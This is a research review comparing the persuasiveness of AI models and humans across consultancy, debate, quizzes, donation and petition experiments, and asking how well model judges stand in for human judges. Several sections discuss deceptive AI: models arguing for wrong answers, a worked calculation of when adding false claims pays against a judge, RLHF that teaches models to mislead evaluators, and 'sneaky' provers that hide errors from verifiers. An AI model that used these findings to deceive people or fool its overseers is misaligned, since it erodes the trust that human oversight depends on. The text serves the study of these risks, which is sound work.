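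A judge also knows that each speaker has an assigned side, whereas a chatbot in an opinion study often hides that it has one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. About a third of them first saw a card quoting its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and the chatbot persuaded these people less. We therefore expect consultancy to be somewhat harder for a model than an opinion conversation, even with the same listener.

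### Persuadees who argue back

A person being persuaded usually knows less than the model and gains nothing by exposing its mistakes, whereas a debater's opponent has the same information as the debater and is rewarded for finding the debater's mistakes. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up, the answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People can still reply, though, and someone who disputes every claim might challenge the model as an opponent would.

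Asking questions doesn't seem to solve this. Judges in consultancy can often ask them, yet *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Arguing harder may not help much either, since conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories weakened belief even among people told to debate the AI.

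Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can tell good advice from bad by talking to the adviser. They wrote 30 hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Students in a trial run got 47 percent right, no better than guessing. Participants answered all 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer.

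Without feedback, people adopted the answer of a consistently wrong model 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a consistently right one. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people adopted the wrong model's answer 21 percent of the time and the right model's 67 percent. People needed this feedback to learn whether to trust the model, and someone being persuaded about taxes or immigration never gets it.

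Arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage only when people had been very confident in their first answer. This suggests that the person being persuaded can take the place of a debate opponent on subjects they know well, but not on others.

### A quiz with an unreliable adviser

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is probably the closest human counterpart of consultancy. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasting.

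For each question, the persuader argued for the right answer or the wrong one, according to a random tag that the quiz taker couldn't see. The quiz taker knew only that the partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. Quiz takers earned money by answering correctly, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

| Persuader | Argued for | Persuader's answer chosen | Correct answers |
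|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 70.2% |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

(With an honest persuader, the last two columns ought to be equal. They may differ because of how the study scored the forecasting questions.)

People followed Claude's honest advice about twice as often as its false advice, but this overstates the truth's advantage because most of them would have chosen the right answer anyway. Compared with people working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 when it wasn't.

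Honest advice had less room to improve accuracy, though, because people working alone already got 70 percent right. On balance, honest Claude removed about 41 percent of the errors (12.2 out of 29.8), and deceptive Claude spoiled about 22 percent of the correct answers (15.1 out of 70.2). So whether the truth had an advantage depends on whether we compare these percentages or the raw changes in accuracy.

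Averaging the honest and deceptive cases gives the usual consultancy test, in which the adviser is right half the time:

Claude: (82.4 + 55.1) / 2 = 68.8 percent correct

H: (78.0 + 62.4) / 2 = 70.2 percent correct

People working alone also got 70.2 percent, so advice from a human persuader didn't help on average. People advised by Claude, the better persuader, did slightly worse than those working alone, though a difference that small could be chance. Khan and colleagues' model judges likewise became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

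Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mostly because people stopped following its false advice. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. After this happened, people followed Claude's advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader did not make people less likely to follow that persuader's advice. Quiz takers can therefore catch a persuader misleading them and become more sceptical of its other advice, but only if they already know one of the answers.

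A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3. On the kinds of question used in both experiments, it did about as well as the human persuaders when giving honest advice and better when giving false advice. People followed its false advice 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.2 percent for false advice from the humans.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and it more often used words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Liu and colleagues attribute part of Claude's lead to those words. They probably don't explain models' lead in general, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the models in their experiments used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive.

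### When the opponent is also the audience

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had the people being persuaded argue back as opponents. They asked 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer randomly assigned each person a side, regardless of their own opinion, and paired them with another participant or with GPT-4. Each side wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion within ten minutes.

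Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. A move towards the opponent's side counted as persuasion. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

This has the form of a debate, but GPT-4 had to persuade the person arguing against it. A debater before a judge can win without changing its opponent's mind.

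Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal information about them than when it was a human without it (95 percent confidence interval, 26 to 161). When GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time (1.812 / 2.812). GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9 percent, which could be chance. Human opponents with the information did no better than those without it.

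In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal information, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Arguing a case for ten minutes apparently makes people more inclined to believe it. This is the best evidence that arguing back can protect people from being persuaded, although the protection may come from defending a side rather than from finding faults in the other one. GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't produce the long lists of facts that work well in ordinary conversations.

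GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal information than without it, but the difference could be chance. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in their *Author Correction*, put the difference in odds at 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6. The original article had reported the difference as significant because of a calculation error.

Even so, 48.7 percent sounds like far more than the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personal information in their 2025 experiments. A rough conversion makes them comparable. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the difference is

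ln(1.487) × (√3 / π) × 30 ≈ 6.6 points

with an interval from about −0.5 to 13.6. An effect of 0.43 points is inside that interval, so the two results don't conflict, and the estimate from the much larger experiments is the better guide. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests that personalisation can be especially potent in live exchanges and cites the GPT-4 debates as an example. But the 2025 experiments also used live exchanges, and the effect there was tiny.

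### Hearing both sides

People who hear two equally good persuaders argue opposite sides might end up with the same views they started with. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 participants, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged whether a claim was true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. The participant then heard either one copy of GPT-4o arguing for an assigned answer or two copies arguing for opposite answers, and judged the claim again. The models could cite scientific sources, and the participants could ask questions.

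| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The two debaters partly cancelled each other out. People changed their answer in 35 to 38 percent of sessions with one consultant and 24 to 28 percent of sessions with two debaters, depending on their views about COVID-19. The changes people made after a debate were more often for the better. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9 percent of sessions with a consultant ended in a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

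Even with a single consultant, judges were persuaded more often when the consultant was right. When the two disagreed, the judge switched to the right answer 75 percent of the time if the consultant was right, and gave up the right answer 51 percent of the time if the consultant was wrong. But judges had started out right more often than wrong, so disagreement corrected about 62 wrong answers and changed about 71 right answers to wrong ones.

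In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue, in turns of up to 100 words, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent when they heard two debaters and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent when they heard one consultant. The debate group started below chance, so some of its improvement might have come just from reconsidering the question. The difference of about 9 points in final accuracy is a safer estimate of what the second side added.

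Both experiments used questions with right answers, where one side can usually find better evidence. On a question such as whether to raise taxes, two good persuaders might cancel out each other's effects almost completely. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o's later corrections roughly cancelled out the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory. We therefore can't infer from a large persuasive effect in a one-sided conversation which of two models would win if the same person heard both.

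### Do models argue better for what they believe?

If a model argued less persuasively for positions it rejects, honest persuaders would have an advantage with or without an opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this weakness in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using debates about moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer.

They asked four models 300 such questions five times each, then reworded the questions and asked them again. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. OpenAI's o3 was the most persuasive, winning more than 70 percent of its debates and earning an Elo rating of +110.7. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rating of +12.9, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had negative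 ratings.

All four had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs. They also won more often as consultants when they did so.

But the judge may already have agreed with them. It picked the same side of a given question in about 85 percent of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. Models train on similar text and often share opinions, so a debater defending its own belief was probably often defending the judge's as well.

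The quality of the arguments also gives little reason to think that models argue better for what they believe. When GPT-5 compared arguments without knowing which ones matched the writer's beliefs, it rated the ones that contradicted those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so lead to more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people. Another possibility is that an unpopular position needs a better argument.

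A model judge can therefore have opinions that a debater must overcome, just as a person being persuaded does. The judge was less consistent with a single consultant, picking the same side 77.7 percent of the time. One-sided argument seems to have moved it from its usual answer more often than debate did, much as Rahman and colleagues found with people.

Having the last word also helped debaters. When they spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. In the conversations that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied, each turn consists of a message from the person being persuaded and a reply from the persuader, so the persuader always has the last word.

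### Ten claims, two of them false

Suppose a model argues that a city should close its centre to cars. It has eight true facts that support the plan and adds two false claims, such as that shops in a nearby town doubled their sales after a similar ban.

The first audience is a reader who hears no other side. If each claim adds the 0.30 points estimated from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the reader can't tell the false ones from the true ones, the reader moves by

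with the false claims: 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 points

without them: 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 points

The false claims add 0.6 points. That may be an overestimate, since inaccurate claims produced almost no gain in those experiments, whereas Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally persuasive. But even if the false claims add nothing, they don't make the model less persuasive unless the reader knows they are false.

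The second audience is a judge who also hears an opponent. The opponent has eight true claims of its own and enough room to rebut both false ones. Let the judge count the claims it still believes and pick the side with more, tossing a coin if they are equal. If the model sticks to its eight true claims, the score is 8 to 8 and it wins half the time. If it adds the false ones, the result depends on whether the judge accepts the rebuttal:

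| | Judge rejects the rebuttal | Judge accepts the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only drops the two false claims | 10 to 8, the model wins | 8 to 8, a coin toss |
| Judge also halves its trust in the other eight | 10 to 8, the model wins | 4 to 8, the model loses |

Let p be the probability that the judge accepts the rebuttal. If the judge only drops the false claims, the model's win rate is

(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

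which is never below one half. Lying still costs nothing, because exposure only puts the model back where honesty would have left it. If the judge also loses trust in the rest of the speech, the win rate is 1 − p, and lying pays only when the judge accepts the rebuttal less than half the time.

An opponent makes false claims a bad strategy only if the judge recognizes a valid rebuttal and then trusts the speaker's other claims less. People seem to lose trust in this way, since Liu and colleagues' quiz takers followed Claude less often after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. Debate training with a judge who did both would teach a model to leave out claims it can't defend, while training on how far the reader's opinion moves would give it no reason to.

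A weak model judge could make the opposite mistake. The weaker judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment usually believed the critic's invented objections. The opponent could also persuade such a judge to reject some of the eight true claims, so honesty would protect the model much less.

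## Are expert debaters better at changing minds in conversation?

Expert debaters change people's opinions more than ordinary people do, but not clearly more than ordinary people picked for their persuasiveness, and much less than AI does. They are the closest human equivalent of a debate-trained model because they have spent years learning to win over judges, so their results are indirect evidence about whether skill at debating carries over to conversation.

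That evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees.

### Debaters, canvassers and laypeople

In the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or allowing more immigration. They then had a typed conversation of up to ten turns, which usually took about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to argue with facts, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

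The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were British survey participants with no preparation. The selected laypeople were invited from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 such participants in a three-week elimination tournament. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had competed for 8.9 years on average, and four were world champions.

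| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points (95% interval) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 |

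AI's effect was about 12.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. The most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

AI's lead was slightly smaller with persuadees who knew more about the issue. It was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th.

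### How much of this is transfer?

The debaters moved opinions by 3.6 points more than random laypeople did. Debating experience may explain some of that, but the debaters also had three weeks' notice, paid research time and a chance at a £1,000 prize. They had chosen the ten positions everyone would argue for, by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively.

The selected laypeople are a fairer comparison, because they competed for the same prizes and earned similar bonuses for doing well against AI. The debaters' lead over them was only 1.1 points. If we treat the two estimates as independent, each with a margin of error of about 1.45 points, the margin on the difference is

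√(1.45² + 1.45²) ≈ 2.1 points

so the debaters might have been a point worse or three points better. (Both estimates use the same control group, so the true margin is probably a little smaller.) Any real lead could also come from the longer preparation or the choice of positions.

Still, the tournament had selected the laypeople for this exact task, and they had twice as much practice at it. The debaters had proved themselves at a different task, yet they did about as well or better. We would expect this if debating skill partly transfers to conversation. But general ability could explain it too, as it could for models, because clever, well-read people may be good at both debating and persuading people in conversation.

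The canvassers' result is another reason for caution. They persuade people for a living, yet they did no better than the selected laypeople. If experience with thousands of face-to-face conversations helps so little in a typed one, the debaters' modest result may reflect the typed format more than their debating skill. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 words in that time, not far short of the 294 words in an average AI reply.

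The study's title now specifies "text-based dialogue", and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that people might be more or less persuasive in speech or face to face. They cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. But that research compared the same message in two formats, whereas a debater who spoke could also say much more than one who typed.

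A model's lead over people can disappear in formal debate. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B competed in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five independent raters rated each debate. The model won 51.2 percent of its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors.

Llama 3.1 405B is older than most of the models in the conversation experiments, so this may not mean that models are better at conversation than at debate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a version of it moved opinions by 8.7 points, close to the elite debaters' 8.3. It therefore seems roughly level with skilled debaters at both tasks, as we would expect if the skills overlap. The comparison is very loose because the debaters, issues and audiences all differed.

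### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and debaters might do the same. For the second experiment, 43 of the 56 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each one had changed the persuadee's opinion, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

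This gave them feedback that debaters rarely get in competition, where they normally learn who won but not how far each listener's opinion moved. These debaters hadn't received it in the first experiment either.

After coaching, the debaters wrote about 10 more words per message (up 19 percent) and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation (up 54 percent). Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Their average effect after coaching was 9.7 points above the control group, the highest of any human group.

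An analysis of only the first two experiments, which gives slightly different figures from the table, found that AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The lead fell by more than the debaters improved, presumably because AI's results also varied between the experiments.

The debaters had only eight hours of coaching, compared with nearly nine years of debating, so more coaching might have helped more. But they already knew what the AI did differently, and knowing this didn't enable them to type six times as much.

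### Limiting the AI

A later test did the reverse, holding the AI to human speed and length. The AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words, both based on the debaters' behaviour in the first experiment.

Models don't follow word limits exactly, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of conversations already completed, the next day's target is

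target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

If the model has averaged 60 words after 40 percent of the conversations, the target for the rest becomes (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Meeting that target brings the final average back to 51 words.

The AI did 4.2 points worse under the limit (2.8 to 5.5) and no longer led the coached debaters. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

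The limited AI had about 70 percent of the unlimited one's effect while writing a sixth as many words per message. Most of its persuasiveness therefore doesn't depend on long replies, which matters when comparing it with debate training, where words are limited. But AI's 4.6-point lead over expert debaters comes largely from how much it can write and how fast.

The limit changed speed and length together, so we can't separate their effects. Someone who waits a minute and a half for two or three sentences may lose interest, but persuadees' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered more than the wait. Their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the partner understood them fell by 6 or 7. They also found the limited AI more human.

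### Did the debaters need fewer claims?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute much of AI's lead to the number of facts it gives. The limit reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, so each doubling adds about the same amount of persuasion.

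We can use the limit to estimate what a doubling is worth. Going from 37 claims to 12 means halving the number about 1.6 times:

log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 1.6 halvings

4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points per halving

The debaters' 54 percent increase after coaching is about 0.62 of a doubling, so it should have added 0.62 × 2.6, or 1.6 points. They gained 1.0, but 1.6 is well inside the interval, so the result is consistent with the explanation so far.

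It does much worse at explaining the tie between the coached debaters and the limited AI. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54 percent increase, the debaters must have gone from about 3.0 claims per conversation to 4.6, while the limited AI made 12. At 2.6 points per halving of the number of claims, the AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points.

Comparing all the groups in the same way shows how much the value of a claim varies:

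| Comparison | Claims per conversation | Difference in effect | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited AI and limited AI | 37 and 12 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited AI and debaters before coaching | 37 and 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited AI and coached debaters | 37 and 4.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Coached debaters and the same debaters before | 4.6 and 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Limited AI and coached debaters | 12 and 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

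If the number of claims fully explained the effects, the values in the last column would be roughly equal. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the highest and lowest. Given the uncertainty in the effects, the first comparison implies 1.7 to 3.4 points per doubling, and the last comparison implies −1.2 to 1.2.

One possible explanation is that the debaters made each claim more persuasive. They wrote fewer messages than the limited AI (4.7 per conversation compared with 6.4), but slightly longer ones, so both wrote about 300 words in total. The AI fitted more than twice as many facts into those words. The debaters must have used the rest of their words for something else, perhaps reasoning, examples or replies to what the persuadee had just written. These are the parts of persuasion where we would most expect debating experience to help.

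The other possibility is that the limit hurt the AI in ways unrelated to facts, such as through the long waits. Doubling the number of claims would then add less than 2.6 points. If the debaters had no advantage of their own, it could add at most about 1.2 points, and losing 25 claims would explain only about 2 of the 4.2 points the AI lost because of the limit.

The paper's analysis, which compared people and AI at equal numbers of claims, is consistent with both. With the limited AI included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Without it, they were 0.9 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. The first result hints that people make better use of each claim, but it depends on including the limited AI.

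As in the 2025 experiments, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. A direct test would give the AI and the debaters the same number of facts and words, and see who persuades more people. A win for the debaters would be much better evidence that debating teaches something useful in conversation than their 1.1-point lead over selected laypeople is.

### Errors and lasting effects

Debating also teaches people to avoid claims that an opponent can show to be false. That caution helps little in these conversations, because persuadees barely noticed inaccuracy, even though some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

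Most of the change in opinion had worn off when the researchers measured it again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15 percent of its original size. If the differences between groups shrank in the same proportion, AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters would be 0.7 points, and the debaters' lead over the selected laypeople would be less than 0.2.

This decline is much larger than in the conspiracy experiments, where the effect had hardly changed after two months. But the follow-up here came much later, and someone who changes their mind about immigration will go on hearing arguments from both sides. The decline also matters less to the comparison with debate than it might seem, because a judge gives a verdict as soon as the debate ends, so winning doesn't require a lasting effect either.

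### Persuading people to give money

In the fourth experiment, persuaders tried to change what people did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional canvasser about donating, or with an AI about something unrelated. The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The persuading AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve.

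Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. These figures give a ratio of 2.7, although the study's abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective. The ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from nothing to 12.8 pence. The difference between the two effects, 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1), is a better measure of the AI's advantage.

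The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more. Participants also rated it higher, even at techniques it hadn't been told to use, such as arousing emotion or getting people to plan how they would act.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers AI's advantage in these experiments robust but the setting narrow. A donation of less than a pound may be a poor guide to larger ones, and canvassers normally ask for money in person. Linch also argues that if AI were generally as persuasive as professionals, we should see more of its influence in the world. Linch's best guess is that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional if persuasion includes things like building relationships and holding the attention of a mass audience.

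That estimate relies heavily on an overall impression, and AI's influence could be hard to see only because few people have yet used it to persuade on a large scale. But Linch's underlying definition of persuasion as "a loose family of abilities" instead of one skill is useful, and there is experimental evidence for it.

### Opinions and actions

The donation experiment had no debaters, so we don't know whether they are better at changing what people do than what people think. There is good reason not to assume that the two go together. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted people as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage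 points.

Conversations that changed opinions more did not consistently produce more signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

These correlations are weak evidence on their own. With so few combinations, a rough calculation gives a range of −0.5 to 0.6 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

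The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Telling people facts about the issue, the approach that works so well on opinions, was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition and the worst of the eight for getting signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Combine all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
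| Start with a small commitment and build up | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Similarly, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 and 0.85 with the effect on support in the two experiments, but at about −0.15 with the effect on signing in both.

The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't support the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need another argument for it, such as a fact about missile costs, but may never have got round to signing anything. A direct request might be enough to get that person to sign.

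If the two effects are separate, a persuader can be good at changing minds and poor at prompting action. The AI did better than the canvassers on both opinions and donations, but one system can have both skills, and it had different instructions for each task. Debating experience should matter more for changing opinions, since debaters have to convince listeners who are undecided or disagree, and debate doesn't teach them to get sympathetic listeners to act.

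## Does what convinces a model judge also convince people?

Some of what convinces a model judge also convinces people. In two studies, a model that learned to satisfy a stand-in for human judges also became more convincing to people. A model judge can predict which of two arguments a group of people will prefer, about as accurately as one member of the group could. But models are poor substitutes for people whose opinions a persuader is trying to change. Some models change their answers when the persuader merely repeats the claim.

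### Weaker debaters before human judges

In their main experiment with human judges, Khan and colleagues used only their strongest debater. With a single debater, we can't tell whether people and models would rank debaters in the same order. In a smaller experiment, they collected 519 human verdicts on two weaker debaters. Model judges had given the three these Elo ratings:

| Debater | Elo rating |
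|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 speeches | 141 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 speeches | 79 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 speeches | −60 |

According to these ratings, a model judge should prefer GPT-4-Turbo to Claude in 59 percent of debates, and Claude to GPT-3.5 in 69 percent.

People also found GPT-4-Turbo the most persuasive. Claude and GPT-3.5 swayed them less as consultants, and their debates led to less accurate verdicts. But people's results with these two weaker models were very similar, even though the larger gap in the ratings was between them. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models differ in what persuades them.

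This is weak evidence. If the verdicts were spread evenly over two debaters and two formats, each combination had about 130 verdicts, so any difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Each debater also argued against a copy of itself, so no human judge had to choose between Claude and GPT-3.5.

There is even less evidence for trained debaters. Arnesen and colleagues tested theirs only on model judges. One of those judges was trained on human verdicts, but we don't know whether people would also prefer the trained debater.

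### Training on a stand-in for people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested their trained models on people. In one task, a model read a story, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to check the answer against the story. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from before or after training.

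The training used three stand-ins for human evaluators. The first was a reward model trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments. The second was a reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. The third, used for programming, was a pair of simple tests rather than a language model. A program earned a reward if it passed both tests, a rule chosen because evaluators in a trial run had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

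| Stand-in used in training | Wrong verdicts by people | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments about stories | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences between replies | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the work was hardly more correct. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, the models misled people far less, so the problem came from the stand-ins, not training in general.

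The story task resembles consultancy, except that the model chose its own side. With no opponent, it became better at persuading both the model judge and people. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on some of the same human verdicts, but that judge became more accurate when the models arguing before it were trained to debate. An opponent may therefore change what a model learns from the same kind of judge, but we would need to show those debates to people to be sure.

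Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained for honest and dishonest persuasion in the same experiment. They repeated three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. A "sneaky" model learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

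People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky model's. The models had learned to write solutions that a small model could check and to hide errors from it, and both skills also worked on people.

The verifier's continued training may explain part of this. A trick that fooled only an early version stopped earning a reward once the verifier had learned to spot it. The judge in Arnesen and colleagues' debate training was never trained on the debaters' speeches, so a trick that worked only on that judge could keep earning a reward. In Kirchner and colleagues' method, though, the verifier can learn only from solutions that someone already knows to be right or wrong.

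### How closely should a model and a person agree?

On single messages, models and people agree only slightly about what changes minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* measures this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The values ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 across models. If messages persuaded each audience half of the time, a model and a person would agree on 50 percent of messages by chance, and these values would mean that they agreed on 54 to 59 percent.

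People barely agree with each other about persuasiveness either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments and chose the same one in 100 of them, compared with about 90 if they had guessed. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which describes a method for generating arguments, two people comparing a pair agreed 56 percent of the time, and a model judge agreed with the majority of people 72 percent of the time.

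We can't compare 72 with 56 directly, because a majority is steadier than one person. Suppose that people on the whole prefer one argument in each pair, and that any one person picks it with probability p. Two people agree when both pick it or neither does:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.56, so p ≈ 0.67

One person would therefore match the general preference about 67 percent of the time, so the model's 72 percent is at least as good. This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is certainly not true, but it shows that a model can often disagree with individuals and still usually agree with the group.

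Correlations need a similar correction. Any measurement contains some random error, which weakens its correlation with everything else. The *reliability* of a measurement is how well it correlates with a repeat of itself. To estimate what the correlation would be without random error, researchers divide by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

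In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model's choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred an argument. Suppose the figure is 0.5, and that the reliabilities are 0.7 for the model and 0.6 for the people:

0.5 / √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.77

A moderate observed correlation could then reflect strong underlying agreement, but a very weak one would stay weak after correction. With the same reliabilities, an observed 0.1 would rise only to 0.15.

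Wen and colleagues' programming task allows the same calculation with real figures. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63. The two simple tests correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, and they give the same result every time, so their reliability is 1:

0.59 / √0.63 ≈ 0.74

The program's correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, or 0.62 after correction. The tests therefore predicted people's approval better than correctness did, which helps explain why training on the tests produced incorrect programs that people approved.

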